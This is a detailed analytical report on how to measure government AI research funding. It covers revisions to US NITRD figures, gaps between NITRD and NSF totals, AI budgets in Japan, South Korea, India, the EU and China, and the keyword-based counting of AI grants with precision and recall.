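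**Wider counting** explains roughly $360 million. The largest part is at NIH, whose crosscut would have been about $186 million smaller if it had kept the AI shares from the previous report. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health had reported only core AI for FY2024. It now also reports AI within human-computer interaction, cybersecurity and data programmes, for a net increase of $85 million. The Department of Energy adds $89 million in cybersecurity and supercomputing facilities, two categories where the 2024 report listed no AI money for the department that year. The department had counted AI in its supercomputing facilities in the 2022 report, so that money seems to have been left out of the 2024 report and restored in the next.

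**Replacing enacted figures with actual ones** probably explains much of the remaining $495 million or so, though some of it may come from recounting that the tables don't show. Congress seldom sets an amount for AI itself, so an agency's "enacted" AI figure is partly a guess about what it will fund, which the agency can replace after making its awards. NSF's FY2024 figure for core AI, before supplementals, rose from $400.1 million enacted to $519.2 million actual. The enacted figure looks like a cautious guess, since NSF had spent $537.7 million the year before.

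The FY2023 total also rose, from a request of $2,647.3 million to an actual figure of $3,121.9 million. But NIH's AI figure for that year rose by $513 million between the two reports, and without NIH the total would have fallen slightly. Upward revisions seem to be normal, but they are not all evidence of extra research. They also make it unsafe to join the latest figure in one report to the earliest in the next.

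### Two figures for NSF

NITRD's figure for NSF does not match the AI total in NSF's own budget requests. The two are usually close.

| Fiscal year | NITRD's figure for NSF ($ million) | NSF's own AI total ($ million) | NITRD compared with NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 673.6 (actual) | 701.78 (actual) | 4% lower |
| 2023 | 698.0 (request) | 734.41 (request) | 5% lower |
| 2024, in the 2024 report | 602.6 (enacted) | 635.65 (plan) | 5% lower |
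| 2024, in the 2026 report | 824.9 (actual) | 635.65 (plan) | 30% higher |
| 2025 | 890.1 (estimate) | 965.18 (plan) | 8% lower |
| 2026 | 516.7 (request) | 655.23 (request) | 21% lower |

A small shortfall is unsurprising because NITRD covers only computing research, while NSF's own total is wider. The odd result for FY2024 comes mostly from comparing an actual amount with a planned one. NITRD's earlier figure was 5 per cent below NSF's plan, as usual. NITRD then replaced it with an actual amount, including supplementals, but NSF's later budget requests still give only the plan.

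NSF's own total rose 52 per cent between the FY2024 and FY2025 plans, but in NITRD's figures NSF's AI money grew by only 8 per cent from FY2024 to FY2025. NSF may already have been spending well above its plan in FY2024, or it may have widened its definition of AI before it gave NITRD the actual figure. In either case, an increase of half in a single year looks less likely.

The gap for FY2026 is harder to explain, because both figures are requests. Part of it probably comes from the way NITRD builds the crosscut. NSF's other computing programmes would shrink by 70 per cent, and the AI part of them would shrink almost as much, from $340.7 million to $104.7 million. NSF's own total held up partly because of an extra $52 million for biology and the geosciences. NITRD has no category for either field, so it may miss some of that money. Even if it missed the whole increase, about $86 million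 of the $138.5 million gap would remain. Neither NSF nor NITRD publishes a reconciliation of the two figures.

### What the totals leave out

According to Federal Budget IQ, the defence figures added in 2022 cover all unclassified programmes, so they exclude classified research. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, takes part in NITRD but has no line in NITRD's budget tables. The amount of missing spending is unknown.

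Defence development is also largely absent from the totals. The bodies that the National Science and Technology Council names in the defence total are mainly research organisations, such as the Air Force and Army laboratories and the Office of Naval Research. The list omits the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, although that office takes part in NITRD. The cost of turning research into a working drone or targeting system is probably mostly excluded. This hardly matters for a forecast of AI methods, since such projects mainly use existing ones. A forecast of military AI would also need the development budgets.

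DARPA's figure appears too low even for research. The agency has reported no crosscut money in any of the last three reports. But the 2024 report attributes a $21 million fall in DARPA's data category to the end of four programmes, including one on protecting AI from deception and another on giving machines common sense. The AI total must therefore leave out at least some of DARPA's spending on AI.

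The reports are also late. The President sent the FY2026 budget to Congress on 2 May 2025, and the supplement describing it appeared a year later, more than halfway through the fiscal year. SCSP complains that the government has no standard, timely and accurate record of AI research funding, and that irregular budget cycles make individual programmes especially hard to follow.

### Other records of defence and energy research

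DARPA's budget documents help with the first of these problems. The Pentagon sends them to Congress each year, and they describe individual research programmes and give the funding for each. A forecaster can use them to decide which programmes count as AI, without relying on DARPA's choice of category. That is a lot to review, since SCSP puts DARPA's total budget for 2023 at $4 billion, of which NITRD counted 8 per cent as AI.

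Programme descriptions also help explain changes in funding. DARPA's core AI money fell by $32.8 million between the FY2024 budget and the FY2025 request, which the National Science and Technology Council attributes to five programmes ending. DARPA funds projects for a few years at a time, so a dip may be weak evidence that its interest in AI has changed.

The federal R&D surveys run by NSF's statistical centre cover a longer period. They record agencies' outlays and their research obligations by field. They usually report on computer science as a whole, which is much broader than AI, so they can't replace NITRD's total. They are more useful for checking agencies' AI figures. If an agency's AI figure jumps while its computer science obligations barely change, the agency has probably either shifted money within the field or changed how it counts AI spending.

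Even the basic figure for the Department of Energy is uncertain. According to the National Law Review's *Biden Budget Proposal Advances AI Priorities*, the department's FY2025 request contained $455 million for AI, including safety and security work and testbeds for large general-purpose models. NITRD's figure for the same request was $359.5 million. Its later estimate for FY2025, based on the enacted budget, was $645.7 million. The department may use different definitions in its own announcements and in its reports to NITRD, but the published figures are not detailed enough to tell.

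The Genesis Mission will make the energy figures more important. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to link the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data, and to use AI to speed up research. The FY2026 proposal predates the mission by six months, so the $530.9 million it contains for energy is a poor guide to what the mission will cost. Later NITRD reports may show a large rise, but much of it could go to computers and to AI for physics, chemistry or materials, with less for AI methods. The split between core and crosscut spending would give a first indication of where the money goes, if the department applies it consistently.

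### The $32 billion target

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, proposed a far larger budget in its 2021 final report. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026.

Excluding the Pentagon's money, which is necessary for a comparison with the target, NITRD's total for FY2025 is $3,336.8 million, about a tenth of the target. The FY2026 proposal contains $2,186.7 million, or 7 per cent of the target. In 2024, SCSP put current spending at "roughly $3 billion", apparently including defence. NITRD has since raised its count, and non-defence research alone now comes to $3.1 billion for FY2024.

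Non-defence AI research spending rose 77 per cent, from $1,753.7 million in FY2021 to $3,105.7 million in FY2024. The Commission wanted spending to double every year, which would have multiplied it by eight over the same period. NIH supplied more than half of the recorded increase, and some of NIH's increase came from its rising AI shares.

SCSP notes that $32 billion is about what the government spends on biomedical research. This comparison makes the target easy to defend as a statement of priorities, but it is weak evidence of how much AI research the country could usefully do, especially if researchers are scarce.

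SCSP wants most new money to go to the five departments and agencies it calls the largest investors in AI research. NASA is one of them, but it reported only $20.7 million of AI research for FY2024, about a fifth of the Department of Agriculture's $108.8 million.

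## What other countries and the European Union publish

Official figures from outside the United States are even harder to use than NITRD's flawed count. Governments often publish a single sum for AI that combines research with computing centres, chips, investment in start-ups, help for companies adopting AI, and training. Many of these sums are also multi-year pledges.

The table lists nine public funders and grades one official figure for each, except China, which has no known official total for AI research. A "usable yearly series" counts AI research by the same rule every year, and no figure in the table meets that standard. "Usable after adjustment" means that the figure is published every year but includes other spending or has breaks in the record. "Announcement only" means a one-off total. Each grade applies only to the figure shown, not to everything the funder publishes.

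| Funder | Official figure | Publisher | What it mixes in | Recurs yearly? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥502.7 billion, FY2026 initial budget | Cabinet Office | Robotics, supercomputers, telecoms, chips, weapons research, adoption, training | Yes | Usable after adjustment |
| South Korea | 4.1 trillion won for AI research, 2027 budget bill | Government | A broad group of "AI-related" projects | Yes | Usable after adjustment |
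| India | ₹20 billion, 2025–26 budget | Finance ministry | Computing, start-up finance, data, training | Yes | Usable after adjustment |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion of EU and national money, July 2026 | European Commission | Computing centres | No | Announcement only |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion, June 2025 spending review | Treasury | Computing, company investment, safety work | No | Announcement only |
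| Canada | C$925.6 million over five years, 2025 budget | Finance department | Computing centres | No | Announcement only |
| France | €109 billion, February 2025 | President's office | Mostly private money for data centres | No | Announcement only |
| Germany | €5 billion for the years to 2025 | Federal government | Research, university posts, computing, adoption | No | Announcement only |
| China | None for AI | Finance ministry gives science totals only | – | No | Nothing to grade |

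### Yearly budgets in Japan, South Korea and India

Japan comes closest to a usable series, because its Cabinet Office adds up the AI items in every ministry's budget. The office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* ("On AI-related budgets for FY2026") puts the total for the year from April 2026 at ¥502.7 billion, about two and a half times the FY2025 figure of ¥196.9 billion. Its FY2025 summary, *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, puts the FY2024 figure at ¥117.6 billion.

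The FY2026 total includes a new item of ¥387.3 billion for the industry ministry to develop general-purpose AI models for robots and other machines. Without it, the total would have fallen by 41 per cent instead of rising. The item is probably the first instalment of a five-year programme that Dataconomy's *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (2025) reported in December. Funding for AI models for science stayed at about ¥2.5 billion, and funding for work on the transparency and reliability of generative AI stayed at about ¥0.8 billion.

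Japan also passes supplementary budgets partway through the year, and these can contain more AI money than the initial ones. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* lists ¥165.3 billion of supplementary AI money for FY2024 and ¥438.0 billion for FY2025. Adding the second sum brings the FY2025 total to ¥634.9 billion, more than the initial budget for FY2026. But the FY2025 supplement followed an economic package of November 2025, so ministries will probably spend much of it in FY2026. If each supplement is counted in the following year, the totals are ¥362.2 billion for FY2025 and ¥940.7 billion for FY2026, and growth is steep again.

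Digital Watch's *Japan to boost spending on semiconductors and AI* reports that Japan will now fund most of its chip and AI spending through regular budgets instead of one-off allocations. A data series that includes only initial budgets would therefore show the switch as growth in spending.

The Cabinet Office's totals are both too broad and too narrow for measuring research. The FY2026 total includes ¥17.7 billion for a national supercomputing network, ¥11.5 billion for future telecoms networks, ¥6.8 billion for research on uncrewed combat vehicles, and a trial of AI in job centres. The science ministry's line for research on new AI techniques is ¥12.2 billion, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The Cabinet Office also leaves out any programme whose AI part it cannot separate. In FY2025, it excluded a ¥161.7 billion telecoms and computing programme that funded AI models for finance, among other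 things. Forecasters of AI methods could build a narrower series by hand from the item lists, and it would be worth the effort.

Japan's AI budget requests are not a useful guide to its final AI budget. Ministries requested ¥188.9 billion for FY2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, but they also submitted some items without specifying an amount. The final budget was 2.7 times the ¥188.9 billion.

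**South Korea's** headline figures have grown even faster. Kaohoon International's *S.Korea Unveils Record AI, Defence Budget* put AI spending in the 2026 plan at 10.1 trillion won, more than three times the 2025 amount. For 2027, Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) gives the science ministry's AI budget as 9.4 trillion won, or 57 per cent of the government's AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. That roughly matches the 67 per cent increase reported in MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding in 2027*.

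Only about a quarter of that total appears as research. The bill assigns 4.1 trillion won of R&D money to AI, one of ten technologies the government has chosen as strategic. Money Today reports that this is 69.1 per cent more than in 2026, which implies a 2026 figure of about 2.4 trillion won.

Much of the rest would go on equipment. According to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026), the government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 advanced processors and 800 billion won on training data, to build a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. Together these come to 4.7 trillion won, which is half of the science ministry's AI budget and the figure The Korea Herald gives for the whole project. The processors alone would cost nearly as much as the 4.1 trillion won research line, so anyone using that line would need to find out whether it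 includes any of them.

Korean growth rates also depend on the starting point. The science ministry's total 2027 budget of 29.6 trillion won is 18.5 per cent above its 2026 budget including a supplementary addition, but 24.5 per cent above the original 2026 budget. MLex's *South Korea to sharply increase AI, future-tech funding in 2027* (2026) uses the second comparison. All the 2027 figures come from a bill that the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026, so they are comparable to budget requests in the United States.

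**India** has a yearly budget line for its IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion over five years. The cabinet set aside 44 per cent of this for computing and 19 per cent for financing start-ups. The 2025–26 budget gave the mission ₹20 billion. The government budgeted ₹5.5 billion for the year before, then cut the estimate to ₹1.7 billion, so the revised figures are much safer to use than the first ones. The budget line excludes AI research that India's other science agencies fund.

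### Taking InvestAI apart

The EU's largest AI announcement was InvestAI, which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched on 11 February 2025 with a headline figure of €200 billion. Protothema (2025) reported that private companies and investors had promised €150 billion of this through an initiative called AI Champions, and that InvestAI itself would add the other €50 billion.

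Even the €50 billion was not all public money. The EU budget would take on some of the risk for other investors, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Of the €50 billion, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

The public part of InvestAI was not all new money either. The Commission planned to take its initial contribution from three existing programmes: Digital Europe, which pays for digital technology and skills; InvestEU, which backs private investment; and Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Horizon Europe's money was already in the EU research budget, so adding InvestAI to that budget would count some of it twice. If the Commission took the money from research grants, the EU's AI spending could appear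 to rise while its AI research shrank.

In July 2026, the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the plan's funding at about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money, most of it not yet guaranteed.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| InvestAI's headline total, February 2025 | €200 billion |
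| The same without the AI Champions pledges | €50 billion |
| The gigafactory plan, July 2026 | €30 billion |
| Public part of that plan, EU and national | Up to €10 billion |
| National governments' pledges, July 2026 | About €3 billion |
| Firm EU money, July 2026 | About €1 billion |

The last row comes from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The national pledges come from a Commission document obtained by Politico, as reported in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. Eighteen of the 27 member states had made pledges, and the Dutch government had said it had no room in its budget. The two sums total €4 billion, or 2 per cent of the headline figure.

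The €10 billion seems to be a maximum. Open Future counts four medium-sized sites and three large ones, and El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* lists EU funding limits of €500 million per site in one category and €1 billion in the other. If the lower limit applies to the medium-sized sites, the EU would pay at most €5 billion. National governments must match the EU's contribution, which would bring the total to €10 billion. Most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have yet to agree.

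It is also hard to say how much of this is research. The public side will promise to buy computing time rather than pay for the buildings directly. The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers, lists researchers, public authorities, entrepreneurs and industry among the users. Only the hours used for research belong in a research funding series, and nobody can count those before the centres open.

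EuroHPC JU moved one of its two deadlines for the AI gigafactories from November 2026 to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*). EuroHPC JU (2026) expected the centres to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. A forecaster who entered €200 billion, or even €10 billion, under 2025 would be recording computing power that did not exist that year.

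A separate €10 billion in EU and national support is for 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers, some of which are already running. EuroHPC JU pays for facilities like these partly with research money. According to its presentation to bidders, its EU budget consists of €2.1 billion from Digital Europe, €1.7 billion from Horizon Europe and €300 million from a programme for infrastructure links. National governments match the EU's contributions. Adding EuroHPC JU's budget to Horizon Europe's would therefore count €1.7 billion twice.

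### Why the modelled European figures are no substitute

The Commission's best-known figure for research alone is the target in its 2021 AI plan to invest €1 billion a year through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe combined. A target doesn't show how much spending grew from one year to the next.

The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* gives yearly estimates for all 27 EU countries from 2015 to 2023. It puts public investment in AI at €69 billion in 2023 and private investment at €188 billion. These figures cover more than research funding, because the OECD and the European Commission designed the method to measure everything that helps an economy use AI. The total includes part of the pay of computing specialists and university teachers, along with spending on equipment, software, company training, brands and design.

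The R&D part is narrower, at about €10 billion each for Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and about €90 billion for the United States. These figures still combine public and private money, so none of them is a government budget.

The OECD estimates a country's AI R&D by multiplying its total R&D by an AI share derived from patents and publications. If researchers publish more AI papers and fewer on other subjects, the estimate of AI spending rises even when no budget has changed. Using these estimates to predict research output would be partly circular, because output is used to calculate them.

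### Commitments in Britain, Canada, France and Germany

The figures for the other four funders are commitments too. Britain's spending review of June 2025 gave £2 billion to the government's AI action plan, which includes public computing and a unit that can invest in British AI companies. Canada's 2025 budget promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that. The new money averages about C$25 million a year.

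French President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, mostly private money for data centres. France's public pledge to the gigafactories is €100 million, according to Antena 3. Germany promised €3 billion for AI in 2018 and raised the sum to €5 billion in 2020, for the years to 2025. That plan has ended, and the total does not show how much ministries spent, or when.

Grant databases are a better source for most of these countries. The OECD has used them to count AI projects in Britain, Canada and France, though not in Germany.

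### Estimating China's spending

China's Ministry of Finance publishes yearly totals for science and technology spending but does not list AI spending separately, and the defence research budget is secret. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper by Acharya and Arnold (2019), estimates that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018.

The estimate multiplies the official total for each kind of research, covering both central and local government, by an assumed AI share. The civilian shares are based on two programmes that publish details of their projects.

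| Type of research | All spending, 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence research | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| **Total** | | | **13.5–57.5** |

For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched a database of its grants for AI terms and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of the grant money. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme put AI at 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent including automation, so the two methods agree only if all automation research counts as AI. Any error here has little effect on the total, because basic research is a small part of it.

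For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programmes, which publish calls for proposals on practical problems. They read 40 calls containing 594 sub-projects. Under a strict rule, they counted the 22 sub-projects that mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. Under a looser rule that also accepted "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics, they counted 85. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold split each programme's money equally among them, which produced AI shares of 3 per cent under the strict rule and 13 per cent under the looser one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 per cent because many of the extra projects involved robots or "smart" infrastructure, where much of the money probably went on hardware.

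For defence, they had no individual projects to examine. The finance ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion yuan larger than the sum of its published items. They treated the whole difference as military, though they thought this very unlikely to be true, and assumed that 60 per cent of it was R&D, following a 2014 study by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao. They then guessed that 1 to 10 per cent of that R&D was for AI. The low figure in the table is not a true minimum, because it also counts the whole difference as military. Excluding defence gives a range of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

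The weakest part of the estimate is the share for applied research, which accounts for about four-fifths of the low total and almost two-thirds of the high one. It is based on calls covering 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4 per cent of the spending it was applied to. The calls date from October 2018 to August 2019, a period that falls mostly after the year being estimated. If Acharya and Arnold had kept the upper share at 13 per cent, the high total would have been about $10 billion.

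Even so, the estimate is good enough to rule out much larger numbers. In 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, said that China's spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators took this to mean public research. That would be more than three-quarters of all the research in Acharya and Arnold's calculation, which comes to about $90 billion on every subject, with defence at its maximum. Doubling their highest estimate for AI still gives less than $17 billion, so I have much more trust in their conclusion that China was not spending tens of billions a year than in either end of their range. They also concluded that Chinese spending was of the same order of magnitude as planned US spending for FY2020.

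Later work has mainly added evidence on defence. Another CSET study, reported by the South China Morning Post, examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and found that China's military could be spending at least as much on AI as the US military. This makes a very low figure for China's military AI spending less likely. It doesn't give a better figure for defence research, because equipment contracts are procurement rather than research.

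The civilian shares are old. Applying them to a recent Chinese science budget would assume that AI's share of research funding has not changed since 2018, which is unlikely after the boom in generative AI. Updating them would require newer grant records and calls for proposals.

### Why state guidance funds are not research spending

Many of the larger claims about China's AI funding rely on its government guidance funds, which are in effect state-backed venture capital. A central or local authority puts in some money and seeks much more from private investors and state-owned companies. The fund then buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand such funds, with $584 billion of committed capital and targets totaling over $1.7 trillion.

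An investment of this kind buys part of a company, and the fund hopes to get its money back, unlike an agency that awards a grant. The company may spend the money on research, sales staff, factories or offices, and Acharya and Arnold expected only a fraction to go to research. They add that many funds preferred safe investments in established companies, or in infrastructure such as industrial parks.

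The announced sums are unreliable even as a measure of investment. Acharya and Arnold showed this with 48 funds that seemed to have some interest in AI:

1. The funds' targets added up to $628 billion.
2. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, which left at most $209 billion.
3. Even a fast-moving fund invested only about 20 per cent of its capital in a year, or some $40 billion across the group.
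4. Most of the funds covered many technologies. With an AI share twice as high as in the research programmes, AI businesses would have received $2 billion to $8 billion in 2018.

So, on generous assumptions, at most $8 billion of the $628 billion announced was invested in AI companies, and only part of that went to research. The investment may still matter to a forecast of China's AI industry. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) found state-directed capital particularly effective in regions that private investors tend to overlook. But the investment belongs in a data series on business investment, alongside American venture capital, a comparison that Acharya and Arnold expected to favour the United States.

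## Counting AI money from individual grant records

Forecasters who distrust agencies' self-reported AI totals can calculate their own. They collect records of every project an agency has funded, use the descriptions to classify which projects are AI research, and add up those awards. They can apply the same classification rule to any agency or year with usable records. Classification is the weak point, because a short abstract may be the only description available.

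Anyone can download a file of all the awards NSF made in a fiscal year, and the abstracts are in the public domain, according to NSF's *Award Search Overview*.

### How the OECD built Fundstat

Fundstat is the OECD's system for analysing public research funding project by project. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021) tested it on AI, using 13 databases from eight countries and the EU.

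| Country | Funders or databases |
|---|---|
| United States | NIH; NSF |
| United Kingdom | Research councils; Innovate UK, which funds business innovation |
| Canada | Institutes of Health Research; Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council |
| Japan | Agency for Medical Research and Development; KAKEN, the database of general research grants |
| Australia | Australian Research Council |
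| France | National Research Agency |
| Netherlands | Dutch Research Council |
| Spain | Programmes under the national research plan |
| European Union | CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects |

Some agencies keep their project data confidential. The OECD can send these agencies its code to run themselves, so that they share only the results.

The sorting relies on a list of key terms, which the team built in six steps:

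1. They merged two existing lists of AI terms, one from NIH's medical subject headings and one from an earlier research paper.
2. They turned each term into a string of numbers with word2vec, a program that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts.
3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals, and picked out those with numbers close to the terms already on the list.
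4. They removed terms that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning on the funders' own project descriptions.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which can mean something else.

A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", or at least two non-core terms. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also describe part of a brain.

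Adding up the money requires two more decisions, which the OECD does not explain in its online summary of the study. One is how to handle projects with no recorded amount. Leaving them out counts their funding as zero, so if older records have more gaps, the early totals will be too low and the estimated growth too high. Filling each gap with the agency's average award for that year is usually safer.

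The other decision is how to divide a multi-year grant among years. Suppose an agency doubles its new three-year awards from $90 million to $180 million a year. If each award is counted in full in its starting year, the series doubles at once. If the money is spread evenly over three years, the series rises to $120 million in the first year, $150 million in the second and $180 million in the third. Spreading gives a better picture of the research under way.

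### What the count found

AI-related funding in the 13 databases grew from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, or about 17 per cent a year. The OECD warns that this slightly overstates the growth, because some databases do not cover the whole period. Excluding four funders that lack consistent data (one each in Canada, Spain, Japan and the Netherlands), the total rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15 per cent a year. The 15 per cent rate is the better one to use, although Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that the OECD did not adjust its figures for inflation.

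The total fell in 2006–07 because of cuts in EU funds, and again in 2014 when NIH's AI funding dropped. EU funding then doubled in 2019, so a trend ending that year depends heavily on one funder.

ITIF reports that combined AI funding from the US agencies NIH and NSF rose from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, and that AI's share of NSF's funding rose from 1.1 to 14.5 per cent. That share seems high compared with NSF's own AI total, which was $702 million in FY2021. That amount would be 14.5 per cent of only $4.8 billion in awards, and Congress gave NSF $8.1 billion in FY2019. The keyword count therefore probably includes projects that NSF would not call AI.

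That fits the OECD's broad definition, which includes applications of AI in other fields. The team also grouped the selected projects into 21 topics, using a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. Six of the 13 funders mostly supported particular AI fields or techniques, and the rest mostly supported applications. Grouping projects by topic is a useful way to check for projects the rule included wrongly, but it can't identify those the rule missed. The OECD's summary gives no rates for either kind of error.

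### Three NSF abstracts

NSF recently awarded $431,987 to North Carolina State University to improve statistical software for ecologists. According to the abstract, the software will suit any group of species that researchers can monitor with "remote sensing and AI classification". In other words, someone else's AI identifies the species and the project analyses the results. A rule with "AI" as a core term would count the whole award, which would be a false positive in a forecast of AI capabilities.

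The opposite error, missing an AI project, is more likely with old grants. In 1989, NSF gave the University of Pittsburgh $59,267 for theoretical work on how artificial neural networks generalise, meaning how well they handle cases they have not met before. Generalisation is a central problem of machine learning, but the abstract does not use the phrase "machine learning". It refers to a "squashing function" and to "internal representations" in multilayer networks. Its one obvious key term is "neural network". The OECD's rule requires more than a single non-core term, so it would miss the project unless the list has "artificial neural network" as a core term.

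The rule might count another old project, a 1992 NSF award for using neural networks in operations research, with applications such as tool wear, product demand and driver comfort. Its abstract also mentions "pattern recognition", an older name for much of what people now call machine learning. If that phrase is on the non-core list, the project has its two terms, and the rule would count a largely applied project but leave out the theoretical one. Small differences in wording also matter. Penn State's *RIA* describes an NSF project on new learning algorithms for neural networks but gives their purpose as "pattern classification", which a list containing only "pattern recognition" would not match.

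Searching grant records for the name of the field is not a reliable way to count AI funding. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found only 1,075 NSF awards active between 1998 and 2017 that contained the term "artificial intelligence", worth $494 million. The same search for "robotics" found 3,074 awards worth $1,375 million. Researchers seem to name their speciality more often than the broader field.

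### Precision and recall

Two measures describe these errors. Let A be the AI money that a rule correctly counts, B the other money it counts by mistake, and C the AI money it misses:

Precision = A / (A + B)

Recall = A / (A + C)

Precision is the share of the counted money that really is for AI, and recall is the share of the real AI money that the rule finds. The counted total is A + B and the true total is A + C, so:

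Counted total / true total = recall / precision

In the table, the true total is always $1,000 million.

| Precision | Recall | AI money found ($ million) | Counted by mistake ($ million) | Counted total ($ million) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | None |
| 60% | 90% | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 50% too high |
| 90% | 60% | 600 | 67 | 667 | 33% too low |

When precision and recall are equal, the money wrongly included equals the money missed, so the total is right even though a fifth of the money counted in the first row went to projects that aren't about AI. These errors don't matter to a forecaster who needs only the total, but they do matter to one who wants to know which universities or methods receive the money.

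Both measures should be weighted by grant size. A rule that sorts 95 per cent of projects correctly can still produce a very inaccurate funding total if it misclassifies one $20 million centre.

Precision also changes as a field grows, even if the rule and everyone's wording stay the same. Suppose a rule catches 90 per cent of AI projects and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others. If 100 of 10,000 equal-sized grants are for AI, the rule counts 90 of them plus 99 false positives, so its precision is 48 per cent. If 1,000 are for AI, it counts 900 plus 90 false positives, and its precision is 91 per cent. The number of AI grants has grown tenfold, but the count has grown only about fivefold, from 189 to 990. AI's share of NSF funding was about 1 per cent at the start of the OECD's series, so false positives may have inflated the early figures and hidden some of the growth.

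### More research or more fashionable wording

Changes in vocabulary usually push the other way. Growth in a keyword count is the product of three factors:

Growth in the count = growth in AI research × growth in recall × (old precision / new precision)

Recall rises when researchers stop writing "pattern classification" and start writing "machine learning" for the same work. Precision falls when an ecologist adds a sentence about AI because reviewers like it. If true funding stays at $1,000 million while recall rises from 60 to 90 per cent and precision falls from 90 to 75 per cent, the count grows by 80 per cent, from $667 million to $1,200 million. The OECD's list is vulnerable to this problem because the OECD expanded it with words from journals and project records. If most of those texts were recent, the list will fit recent abstracts best.

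The wording of abstracts can change quickly. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the frequency of these terms rose by 52 per cent at NSF, 54 per cent at UKRI and 27 per cent at NIH, while the length of abstracts hardly changed. The terms are markers of style, not AI topics, so the result doesn't show that keyword counts of AI have drifted. But computing, one of the most important areas for counting AI grants, was among the areas with the largest increases at NSF, so its newer abstracts would be among the least similar in style to those used to train an older classifier.

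The subject codes in a database can also change. F.R.S.-FNRS, the research fund for French-speaking Belgium, found that AI's share of applications rose by about two percentage points in 2023, to 8.2 per cent. ChatGPT had appeared the year before, but the fund also introduced new subject codes in 2023, some of them specifically for AI. The fund says it cannot separate the two effects.

People can separate them by reading a sample of projects. The procedure has to cover projects that the rule rejected as well as those it accepted:

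1. Choose an early year and a late year, and draw projects at random from the counted and uncounted groups in each.
2. Remove the dates and mix the projects together.
3. Have at least two readers label each project under one written definition, judging the work it proposes and ignoring its choice of words.
4. Use the labels to estimate the true total in each year, giving larger awards more weight.
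5. Keep the labelled sample fixed, and test every later version of the rule on it.

The next table shows how this works with invented figures.

| $ million | 2005 | 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword count | 300 | 900 | 3.0 times |
| Share of it that readers accept as AI | 80% | 70% | |
| AI money correctly counted | 240 | 630 | |
| Money outside the count | 4,700 | 5,100 | |
| Share of it that readers label as AI | 2% | 1% | |
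| AI money missed | 94 | 51 | |
| **Estimated true total** | **334** | **681** | **2.0 times** |

Here the count tripled but the research only doubled. Changes in the rule's accuracy account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

Finding the missed projects takes the most work. If readers check 300 uncounted projects from 2005 and find six on AI, the true share of AI among uncounted projects could be from about 1 to 4 per cent, or roughly $40 million to $200 million. Sampling extra projects that contain exactly one non-core term would help, since many of the missed projects are probably among them.

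### Newer classifiers and databases

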